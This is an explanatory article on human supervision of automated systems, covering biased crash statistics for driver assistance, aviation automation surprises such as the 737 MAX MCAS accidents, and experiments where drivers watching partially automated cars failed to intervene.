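In 2021, interstates carried 26% of American traffic but had only 10% of the crashes. If drivers used a system for half of their interstate miles and nowhere else, and it had no effect on safety, driving with the system on would account for 13% of all miles and 5% of crashes. The rest of driving would account for 87% of miles and 95% of crashes. Cars would travel 2.8 times as far between crashes with the system on as with it off, only because interstates have fewer crashes per mile.

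Goodall (2024, cited in Cicchino) adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

Comparing only motorway miles would help but would not be enough. Drivers use partial automation less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road. If they also switch it off in heavy rain or roadworks, the hardest miles count as manual driving. A crash just after the driver takes over may also count as manual, unless the company counts such crashes under partial automation.

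A fair comparison also needs similar drivers and cars. Even without automation, a new car with an experienced owner would probably crash less often than the national average. A driver's crash rate can also change with mileage, because crashes do not rise in proportion to distance, according to a review cited by PARTS.

Crash rates depend on what counts as a crash. PARTS cites a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that recorded 64.9 crashes per million miles. At that rate, someone driving 15,000 km a year would crash about every 20 months. The drivers were mostly young men in a busy city, but few motorists report crashes to the police nearly that often. If a carmaker compares crashes in its own cars with all police-reported crashes, its cars will look too safe if it counts only severe impacts and too dangerous if it counts every bump.

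A fair test would compare the same kinds of drivers on the same roads in similar conditions, with partial automation on and off, and count crashes the same way in both cases. Carmakers already collect much of the necessary data from their cars. NHTSA now lists Tesla among the 13 companies in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), but the partnership has not yet published a comparison based on whether drivers had partial automation switched on.

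## Automation surprises, from cockpits to cars

Crash records seldom show what a driver expected the car to do. Researchers first studied operators' expectations of automation in airliners, where computers took over much of the routine flying in the 1980s and pilots became supervisors. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Researchers found that these surprises happened even to experienced pilots, and often when the equipment was working as designed. Drivers supervise their cars with far less training than pilots have, and usually with less time to correct a problem.

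### What surprised the pilots

Wiener (1989) studied crews flying the Boeing 757, an early airliner with computer screens and a programmable flight computer. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. About 55% of those with more than a year's experience on the 757 agreed that it still surprised them. Wiener reported that pilots in these cockpits most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

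Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for the events behind those answers. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. About two thirds of these pilots said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Among pilots who had never flown a computerised cockpit before, 54% said this, compared with 11% of those who had. Pilots who had problems to report may have been more likely to reply.

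In one of the stories, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruising altitude in the flight computer. When they reached the point where the aircraft should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

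Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen knew the aircraft well and six were finishing their training. Most handled routine tasks such as changing the route without trouble, but unusual situations exposed gaps in their knowledge. When the researchers asked how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 described pulling the throttle levers back and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. At that speed, the automatic throttle would have pushed the levers forward again, because pulling them back is enough only above 64 knots.

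The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the guidance had been.

### How a surprise develops

An automation surprise usually starts some time before the operator notices it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how a gap opens between what the operator thinks the automation will do and what it will actually do. A wrong entry can cause this, as can a mode change that the system makes by itself. The displays may show the change, but crews generally notice only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

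Woods and Sarter found that surprises were most likely when three conditions coincided: the system acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator didn't fully understand it, and it gave weak feedback about its current and next actions. They and Charles Billings, who had written NASA's guidance on designing automation around pilots, treated these surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. They objected to blaming either pilot error or too much automation, because each explanation put the fault on only one side.

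Many surprises involve a mode error, an action that would be right in one state of the system but is taken in another. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Its pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, this also switched the automation to "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

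In another airliner, pilots used one display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 660 feet a minute. A pilot who wanted that angle but was in vertical-speed mode would descend almost four times as fast.

A mismatch between what pilots expect and what the autopilot is doing can also last for much of a flight. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) attributes the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983, partly to an autopilot that stayed in "heading" mode when the pilots expected it to follow the programmed route.

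Incident reports fit this account fairly well. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 234 surprises among reports that American airline crews filed about events in 2012. In 64% of the surprises, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. When an aircraft strayed off course, air traffic controllers spotted it before the pilots 63% of the time. Crews mostly report events serious enough to affect safety, so everyday surprises may differ.

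The pilots' own actions set off 66% of the surprises for which Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger. In about half of those cases, however, the pilots were reprogramming the system to follow new instructions from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busiest, compared with 13% in cruise.

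### A cruise control with a hidden state

The same kind of error can happen with much simpler machines. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe an incident in Degani's car. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 mph (64 km/h). When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and the car had no light to remind him.

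At his exit he took his foot off the accelerator, expecting the car to slow down for the bend at the end of the ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control came back on with a jolt, and he lost control as the car sped into the junction, where there was no other traffic.

Degani had worked with Kirlik and Shafto on ways to describe such devices as state machines, which list the states a device can be in and the rules for moving between them. This cruise control had five states.

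| State | Who controls the speed | If the driver's foot is off the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | Car keeps slowing |
| 2. On, no speed set | Driver | Car keeps slowing |
| 3. Speed stored, after the driver has braked | Driver | Car keeps slowing |
| 4. Engaged, with the driver pressing the accelerator to go faster | Driver | Car slows to the set speed, then changes to state 5 |
| 5. Active | Cruise control | Car holds the set speed |

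Pressing "set" moves the system from state 2 to state 5. Pressing the accelerator moves it from 5 to 4, braking moves it from 4 or 5 to 3, and "resume" moves it from 3 back to 5. The driver starts all of these changes. The only automatic change is the return from state 4 to state 5, which happens when the car has slowed to the set speed.

The switches on the dashboard looked the same in states 2 and 4, yet lifting off the accelerator had different results. Even a driver who knew the whole table by heart could not predict what the car would do without remembering what had happened ten miles earlier. The display would have been adequate if, for any two states s₁ and s₂ and any action a,

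display(s₁) = display(s₂) implies result(s₁, a) = result(s₂, a).

If two states look the same to the user, the system should respond the same way in both. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, developed a mathematical way to check whether a display gives its user the information they need. Designers can use it before they build anything. In this car, a display that showed which of the five states the cruise control was in would have passed the check.

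The driver gets no early clue from the car's behaviour either. If the car loses 0.7 m/s every second while coasting, it takes about 13 seconds to slow from 60 to 40 mph, during which states 2 and 4 feel identical. Touching the brake would have removed the ambiguity, because braking leaves the driver in control of the speed in any state, but a driver has to suspect a problem before trying that.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

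Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The system, MCAS, tilts the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like the previous version of the 737. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, found an ambiguity in MCAS much like the one in the cruise control.

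The autopilot can also move the stabiliser. If it fails and tilts the nose down, a pilot who pulls back on the control column trips a switch under the cockpit floor, which stops the stabiliser motor. But MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so the design disables the switch whenever MCAS is active. A pilot who does not know which system is moving the stabiliser cannot predict whether pulling back will stop it.

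The crew of Lion Air flight 610, the Indonesian aircraft, did not know that MCAS existed. At takeoff, a faulty sensor on the left side set off a device that shakes the captain's control column to warn of a stall. Other alerts followed because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crew then retracted the wing flaps, which allowed MCAS to act on the sensor's false readings.

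The handoff between the two pilots failed, as did the one between the pilots and the machine. The captain used a thumb switch on the control column to correct the stabiliser after each of 21 activations, but he never mentioned it. The aircraft was properly balanced when he asked the first officer to take over, and the first officer may not have known how much correction had kept it that way. He did not use the thumb switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

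The hidden state does not fully explain the accidents. Barshi and colleagues point out that the crews were confused before MCAS activated, and that a continuous stall warning just above the ground would frighten anyone and make it harder to reason. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, but still crashed. Knowing that a mode exists may not be enough when pilots must attend to several alarms while the system keeps acting.

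Barshi cites Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who call such automation "strong, silent, and wrong". Engineers cannot prevent every error in a powerful system, but they can make it show more clearly what it is doing.

### How common are surprises, and what causes them?

Andre and Degani themselves called "automation surprise" an ill-defined phrase, and it can cover anything from a moment's puzzlement to a crash. Most cases are minor. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that they experienced about three a year, or about one in every 110 flights at the typical 28 flights a month. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

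Researchers also disagree about what causes automation surprises. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute them to operators who trust the automation too much and stop checking it. Rankin, Woltjer and Field base their model on how people make sense of events: pilots fit what they see into their current understanding and revise it only when the mismatch becomes too large. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used answers from the Dutch survey to compare the two models.

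| Question | Prediction if pilots trust too much | Prediction if pilots misunderstand | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the system fall afterwards? | Considerably | Not necessarily | No change for 59%, a marked fall for 9% |
| Who noticed the problem? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot in 89% of cases, an alert in 7%, the other pilot in 5% |
| What was the main cause? | Too much trust, or losing track of the situation | Not knowing how the system works in that situation | Most often "system malfunction" |

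De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers fit the sense-making model on all three points. The result on trust is the clearest, and the other two are less convincing. A survey that asks pilots about surprises they remember will find that they noticed most of them, and it cannot count those that nobody noticed. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, controllers detected a fifth of the problems before the pilots did or at the same time.

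The finding on causes depends on how one reads the pilots' answers. Pilots blamed a malfunction in 63% of events. De Boer and Dekker counted this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems rarely fail, which is a reasonable inference but not something the pilots said. Pilots may also find it easier to blame the equipment than to admit they had stopped checking it. They named lack of knowledge as a cause in 19% of events and too much trust in 21% (38 answers, or 12% of all the reasons given).

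Tests of pilots' knowledge provide better evidence that they misunderstand their systems. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share who gave complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. Pilots evidently found some kinds of behaviour much harder to understand than others, which is hard to explain by trust alone.

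The disagreement matters for cars because the remedies differ. If drivers trust the car too much, the car should check that they are watching. If they misunderstand it, they need simpler systems, clearer displays or better training. Both explanations could be true, since a driver who pays attention can still misread what the car is doing.

### Three ways a car can surprise its driver

Barshi describes a supervisor as "on the loop", meaning they do not control the machine directly but must be ready to step in. A driver using partial automation is in this position and has to keep track of two systems that can switch off separately.

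Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h when lane centring stops because the road markings have worn away, while adaptive cruise control stays on. The car has changed from Level 2 to Level 1, but its speed, engine noise and distance from the car ahead are the same. The only signs of the change may be a small symbol, a chime or a slacker steering wheel. A light grip on the wheel, which was enough a moment ago, no longer keeps the car in its lane.

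A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. On a straight road, a car pointing half a degree off course reaches the line in about three seconds. On a bend with a radius of 800 m, a car whose front wheels straighten reaches it in 1.2 seconds, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react to a surprise will already be over the line.

If the car also slowed down when the automated steering stopped, the driver would probably notice sooner. But slowing on a motorway can surprise the driver behind, so designers may prefer an obvious sound or a vibration.

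Adaptive cruise control can also speed up unexpectedly. Suppose a driver has set it to 120 km/h but has spent twenty minutes behind a lorry doing 80. The driver moves onto an exit ramp, the lorry stays on the motorway, and the car starts to accelerate because nothing is in front of it. At 1 m/s², it reaches 91 km/h after three seconds and needs 29% more distance to stop than it did at 80. Like Degani's car, it is returning to a speed that the driver chose and forgot. Most current cars display the set speed, but the driver has to remember that the car will return to it when the road ahead clears.

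If the lorry ahead changes lanes to avoid a broken-down van, the car may accelerate towards the van while its driver waits for it to brake.

Emergency systems cause a different kind of surprise. Automatic emergency braking is normally ready at all times, so the driver has no mode to lose track of, but the driver cannot see how close the system is to braking. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. Phantom braking can cause both at once. When steering assistance quietly stops, the driver may feel no jolt, and the surprise comes only when the car starts to drift.

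Unexpected steering is harder to handle because the driver may be holding the wheel. In the German Aerospace Center's experiments, many drivers resisted an automatic swerve that would have avoided a collision. A driver who feels the wheel move has to judge whether the car is correcting a drift, avoiding an obstacle or making a mistake, and each calls for a different response.

### Mode confusion on a Swedish motorway

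In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) studied how drivers cope with more than one level of automation by putting 16 people in a modified Volvo XC90 on a fast road in Gothenburg. The car had real Level 2 assistance and appeared to have Level 3, but in Level 3 a person hidden in the back seat drove. All the participants owned cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers explained both systems to them before the drive.

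During drives of about 45 minutes, eight of the 16 drivers mistook one mode for another or were unsure which was on. This happened 25 times in total. Some kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road in Level 3, which was unnecessary but harmless. Others let go of the wheel in Level 2 because they thought the car could manage without them.

| Type of error | Cases | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | 25 | 8 |
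| Doing something wrong or unnecessary, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 37 | 5 |
| Failing to do something the car required | 2 | 2 |

Both cases in the last row involved taking back control from Level 3. The drivers had to press buttons on the steering wheel, but they moved their hands to a different position on it instead. They apparently mistook the takeover request for the reminder that Level 2 gives when it does not detect the driver's hands. Moving their hands would have been the right response to that reminder.

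Novakazi and colleagues also tested two sets of displays, including a new one they designed to make the driver's responsibility clearer. Mode confusion occurred 10 times with the older display and 15 times with the new one. They were not measuring which display was better, and the numbers are too small to show that the new one made things worse, but the results provide no evidence that clearer symbols solved the problem. They attributed 24 of the 25 cases to drivers misunderstanding what each system was for, which supports the view that surprises start with a faulty understanding.

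A study of sixteen people using an unfamiliar car cannot show how often owners make such mistakes after a year. The drivers also could not easily learn from the consequences, because the person in the back seat kept the car safe in Level 3. Novakazi and colleagues cite earlier studies by Wilson's and Banks's teams with similar results, including drivers who thought a Level 2 system was on when it was off. This mistake is probably the most dangerous form of mode confusion, because neither the driver nor the car is controlling the steering or speed.

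### When the software changes

Engineers wrote explicit rules for older systems, so they could list every mode and the conditions for changing between them. Many newer systems that drive under supervision rely on neural networks trained on large amounts of recorded driving. These cars still have a few modes, such as on and off, but their behavior while on depends on the whole scene ahead, so no manual can list all the conditions under which they will brake, wait or change lanes.

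Learned software may be easier to predict in some respects. If the car approaches a junction much as a person would, the driver can draw on experience of how people drive. The car will also hand back the steering less often if it can follow a road with worn markings. But its mistakes may not follow any pattern the driver can see. A car that has turned left correctly at the same junction every day may hesitate there because of an unusual shadow or a parked lorry.

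Drivers' experience with an automated system is weaker evidence of its reliability than it feels. If a car handles a junction correctly 200 times in a row, the driver can be 95% confident only that it fails there less than about 1.5% of the time. Someone who passes through twice every working day could still see several failures a year.

Over-the-air updates weaken the guide further, because those 200 successes were with the old software. An update can make a car fail less often and still leave its driver worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version makes a mistake on one trip in ten, always at the same slip road. The driver learns to watch for it and catches 99% of the mistakes, so one gets through every 1,000 trips. The new version makes a mistake on only one trip in 100, but it could happen anywhere, and the driver catches only 80%. Now one gets through every 500 trips,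 twice as often as before.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how much better the new version is and how attentive the driver remains. The closest evidence comes from the cockpit. The pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed were flying with three slightly different versions of the flight management software. They submitted 54 reports of trouble entering data, most often because a format that worked in one version did not work in another. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format, and the confusion sometimes contributed to aircraft breaking altitude limits. These professionals were dealing with small differences in how to type an instruction. A car update can change how the car drives, and its owner may get no more than a list of new features on the screen.

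Carmakers could test new software for predictability as well as safety by pausing a recording of a drive just before the car acts and asking experienced owners what the car will do next. If their answers became less accurate after an update, the carmaker would know that drivers needed time to relearn the car.

A display of what the car plans to do would help with both rule-based and learned software. Trippe and Mauro recommend that cockpits show the path the aircraft will follow, so that pilots can catch a mistake before the aircraft acts on it. A pilot in cruise may have minutes to compare that path with the intended one, but a driver has seconds and must look away from the road to see the screen.

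## Why drivers who are watching still fail to intervene

Some drivers who supervise partial automation look straight at an obstacle and let the car run into it. In the best-known experiment, 21 of 76 drivers did this, although researchers had told them that they would have to deal with objects in the lane themselves.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied people running automated industrial plants, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because people make mistakes at it, but leave a person to handle whatever the machine cannot. Stepping in when something unusual goes wrong takes more skill than routine operation, yet the person gets less practice as the machine improves. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) applies this argument to cars. People who only monitor a system can lose track of what it is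 doing, which researchers call being "out of the loop", and may also lose some of their manual skill.

A driver who covers 15,000 km a year gets 15 chances a year to practise intervening if the car needs help every 1,000 km, but only one chance in about seven years if it needs help every 100,000 km. The more reliable car will still crash less often unless its driver becomes more than 100 times as likely to fail at each intervention. But with less practice, each intervention becomes harder, which takes away some of the benefit of needing fewer of them.

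Three things can explain why a driver fails to intervene after half an hour of automated driving, which is too short a time for lost skill to be the cause. The driver's attention may wander, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. They may trust the car too much in general and check on it too rarely, which researchers call complacency. Or they may see the hazard and wrongly predict that the car will deal with it.

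These causes often occur together. A reminder to look at the road may help a driver who has looked away, but it won't help one who is already looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake.

### A bag in the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. Its main result comes from the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later timed those 76 drivers' reactions from video.

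Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another XC90 around a rural test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The researchers had told the participants to supervise continuously and given potholes and objects in the lane as examples of reasons to intervene. Sixty had received classroom training. If they looked away too long or too often, a reminder appeared on the instrument panel. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got reminders if they let go.

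After 30 minutes the road passed over a crest, and the drivers could see an object in their lane about 200 m ahead. For some it was a garbage bag and for others an inflatable dummy of a stationary car. The vehicle in front then hid the object for about five seconds before suddenly moving out of the lane when the object was about 60 m, or three seconds, away. The participants' car did not brake or warn them. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fully on a dry road could have stopped about 10 m before the object.

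Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 who hit it braked, and about half of them never started to steer.

| Drivers | Number | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Stationary car in the lane | 30 | 8 (27%) |
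| Garbage bag in the lane | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would handle the object | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

None of the conditions the researchers varied made a clear difference to the number of crashes. Three of 15 drivers crashed in the group that did best, which faced a stationary car in the lane and did not have to hold the wheel, compared with five of 15 in the group that did worst. With groups that small, the gap could easily be due to chance.

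Trust did divide the drivers sharply, but they were asked after the event how far they had trusted the car to handle this particular situation. That is close to asking whether they had expected it to cope, so it is a weaker measure of their general trust. In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

Drivers who have just crashed may explain what they did by saying they trusted the car, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 drivers who reported it steered clear.

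The third experiment timed drivers' reactions, so this evidence does not depend on their memories. The typical driver looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object but began to steer only about 1.5 seconds before. Drivers who faced the stationary car showed surprise two seconds earlier than those who faced the bag, but did not steer significantly earlier. Some of the delay between surprise and steering was reasonable, because the vehicle ahead hid the object for most of that time.

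Once the object came back into view, the drivers' expectations seem to have mattered more. Those with low trust typically steered 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust steered 1.10 seconds before. A hard swerve takes about 0.85 seconds, so the typical high-trust driver had about a quarter of a second to spare.

Wandering attention probably contributed too. Just before the object appeared, the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. Tivesten and colleagues examined the whole half-hour and found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Drivers who responded slowly to the reminders, or who kept their eyes unusually fixed on the centre of the road, were also more likely to crash. A driver who stares straight ahead may look attentive to a camera or a researcher without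 thinking about what the car will do next.

### Testing the wrong prediction

Pipkorn and colleagues describe another experiment that isolates the effect of expectation more clearly. In it, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which does not react to traffic. When the vehicle ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the others. Both groups had left their speed to the car, but only the adaptive cruise control users had reason to expect it to slow down.

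If drivers fail to intervene because they do not realise they are needed, telling them should help. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that no one crashed when a car issued a takeover request before the same kind of event. Those drivers had also been given different instructions, because their system was fully responsible for driving until it issued the request. But the result suggests that drivers can avoid the object when they know it is their job.

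A partly automated car cannot warn the driver of an obstacle it has not detected, but it could show its planned path, as Trippe and Mauro recommend for cockpits. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which projecting that path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to failures that came without a warning.

### Hands on the wheel

In the Swedish experiments, drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer earlier than those who could let go. This result matters for regulation because a requirement to hold the wheel is easy to enforce and seems a sensible way to keep drivers ready.

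Other studies have found that holding the wheel helps. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel, which helped more of them correct the car when it drifted out of its lane.

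The type of failure may explain the disagreement. A driver holding the wheel may feel the car drift and can correct it with a small movement, but the wheel feels no different when the car is driving steadily towards a stationary object. Holding the wheel also makes it harder to use a phone, but the Swedish experiments could not measure this benefit because their drivers had no phone task.

### Training and experience

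Instructions may fail because drivers hear a few minutes of explanation and then spend half an hour in a car that makes no mistakes. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested how much training matters. Their team at Virginia Tech modified an Infiniti Q50 so that its steering assistance could be made more or less capable. They then trained 96 drivers to expect one version or the other, so that the training matched the car for only some of them.

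The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text or watch a video during some of the trials. In the seventh of 12 trials, either the car left its lane or a slow-moving vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

Drivers whose training had raised their expectations took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, regardless of what the car could do. But neither training nor the car's capability affected how quickly drivers responded to the surprise event. The four groups and two types of event left only about 12 drivers in each combination, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

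Several drivers relied on the adaptive cruise control to slow for the slow vehicle instead of braking themselves. This was more reasonable than expecting a car to stop for a garbage bag, because adaptive cruise control is meant to slow for moving vehicles.

The surprise event changed the drivers' behaviour more than the training had. Afterwards they were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, although their stated trust in the system did not change significantly. Drivers' stated trust in a car is therefore an imperfect guide to how closely they will supervise it.

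In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) followed 45 drivers through five simulated city commutes over about ten days. Twenty-two used a system that handled everything. The other 23 used one that reached its limits five times per drive and gave them four seconds' notice to take over. Both systems tracked the driver's gaze and warned drivers who looked away for five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any half-minute.

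Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or to a construction barricade 50 m beyond it, and it gave no warning. At 30 km/h, the drivers had almost six seconds between the sign and the barricade.

| | System with no earlier limits | System with frequent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
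| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who were used to taking over reacted sooner. In a random pair with one driver from each group, the driver who had experienced the system's limits would have been faster about two thirds of the time. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since the less capable system gave its drivers about 25 chances to practise taking over.

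But the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies, one in spring and the other in autumn, and did not assign drivers to them at random. The drivers who encountered the system's limits trusted it less before their first drive, so they may have been more cautious from the start. No one drove the route manually for comparison, and some people might have slowed late for the 10 km/h sign in any car.

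Gaze monitoring did not prevent these failures. The drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout the five sessions. Among drivers whose system had no limits, long glances away seemed to become more common over the first four drives, but the researchers did not test that change statistically. A monitor that counts only glances of five seconds or more would miss a shift from half-second glances to two-second ones.

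### Waiting even when the car cannot cope

Drivers can respond late even when they do not expect the car to act. Lee and colleagues told 48 drivers that their simulated car could not detect or respond to any hazard. When driving manually, most reacted before a potential hazard became a real one, for example while a pedestrian was still walking towards the kerb. They more often waited until the danger had developed when the car was steering and controlling its speed.

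The drivers had no reason to think the car would brake, so something else must have delayed them. They may have hesitated because intervening is more disruptive than easing off the accelerator. A person who is driving can ease off slightly as a precaution, with no drawback. A supervisor usually has to switch the system off and then on again, and Lee's participants had been told to keep it on as much as possible. Drivers on real roads get no such instruction, but they may still put off intervening when it might prove unnecessary.

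Attention also declines with time. Lee's team describes a study by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Those supervising automation did about as well overall as those driving manually, but their performance declined faster during the drive. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. Short experiments may therefore underestimate the problem.

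### Evidence that drivers stay engaged

Not all the evidence points towards inattention. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied people who had never used partial automation, on American highways, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Participants drove with and without it while researchers recorded their brain activity and tested their attention to the road. They then took the car home for six to eight weeks and came back to repeat the tests.

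At first, the behavioural tests suggested that drivers paid more attention to their surroundings with partial automation on than when driving manually. The brain recordings showed no sign that attention or mental workload fell. New users may well watch an unfamiliar system closely. By the end of the study, attention under partial automation had fallen on the simpler of two stretches of highway.

During the weeks at home, drivers used the system more than 70% of the time but used it less when driving was demanding. They did more unrelated tasks as the weeks passed and received more warnings from the car. The increase in unrelated tasks did not depend on whether the automation was on, so Strayer and colleagues doubt that over-reliance caused it. Drivers may have become more relaxed in a car they knew.

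These findings weaken the claim that partial automation immediately makes people stop paying attention. They provide less evidence about whether an attentive driver will intervene. Drivers on the Swedish track were looking at the road when they crashed, and many of them might have scored as engaged on measures of attention.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 drivers who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks around Boston. Cameras recorded how often they used phones, ate, reached for things or took both hands off the wheel on motorways and similar roads. In the last two weeks, the odds of such behaviour were higher with partial automation on than in manual driving.

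In two of the three groups, the behaviour became more common with practice. Drivers in the third group were distracted from the start, spending 23% of their recorded driving time on tasks that occupied their eyes and hands, compared with 12% to 13% in the other groups. Their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups were taught mainly about its limits. This resembles the Virginia Tech result, but the third group also had newer software and only nine members, so training may not explain the difference.

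Strayer's drivers also spent weeks with their cars, and the two studies' results may differ partly because they compared different things. If people use automation mainly on easy stretches of road, and also choose those stretches to check their phones, automation and phone use will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

### From the test track to the road

The 28% crash rate in the Swedish experiments is not an estimate of how often drivers fail on the road. With only 76 drivers, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 39%. All of the drivers were supervising automation, so the experiments also don't show how many would have hit the object if they had been driving themselves.

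The experimental setting probably made crashes more likely, because participants knew they were in a study, with a researcher in the back seat, and may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. The choice of object probably explains little. Some drivers might have thought it safe to drive over a bag, but drivers hit the dummy car just as often.

Other features made crashes less likely than they would be in everyday use. The drivers had just received instructions that few car buyers get, and reminders kept them looking at the road. They had seen the system work for only 30 minutes, whereas an owner may have seen it work for a year. Pipkorn (2022) warns that simulators can exaggerate the effects of automation because people take more risks when they cannot be hurt. Using a real car on a test track avoids part of that problem, since drivers feel the car move and see a real road.

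Drivers in crashes on public roads have also failed to act for stationary hazards, but often because they were distracted or impaired. Two Ford cars in hands-free mode struck stopped vehicles in Texas and Pennsylvania in 2024. According to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), the Texas driver was searching for navigation information on the car's screen, and the Pennsylvania driver was impaired and using a phone. Neither crash clearly shows a driver who watched the hazard and waited for the car to act.

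Pnina Gershon, who studies such systems at MIT, describes another habit, "check behaviors", in which some drivers glance at the road long enough to prevent an alert but too briefly to restore their attention. If such a driver crashes during a glance, the recording will show their eyes on the road.

A crash in December 2022 looks more like the staged event. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a car with navigation-assisted driving on a straight, well-lit urban expressway. The car was approaching cones, construction signs and an engineering vehicle with its tail lights on. It gave no warning, and emergency braking and steering came too late to avoid the engineering vehicle. The article attributes the crash to over-reliance on the system but does not establish whether the driver was looking at the road.

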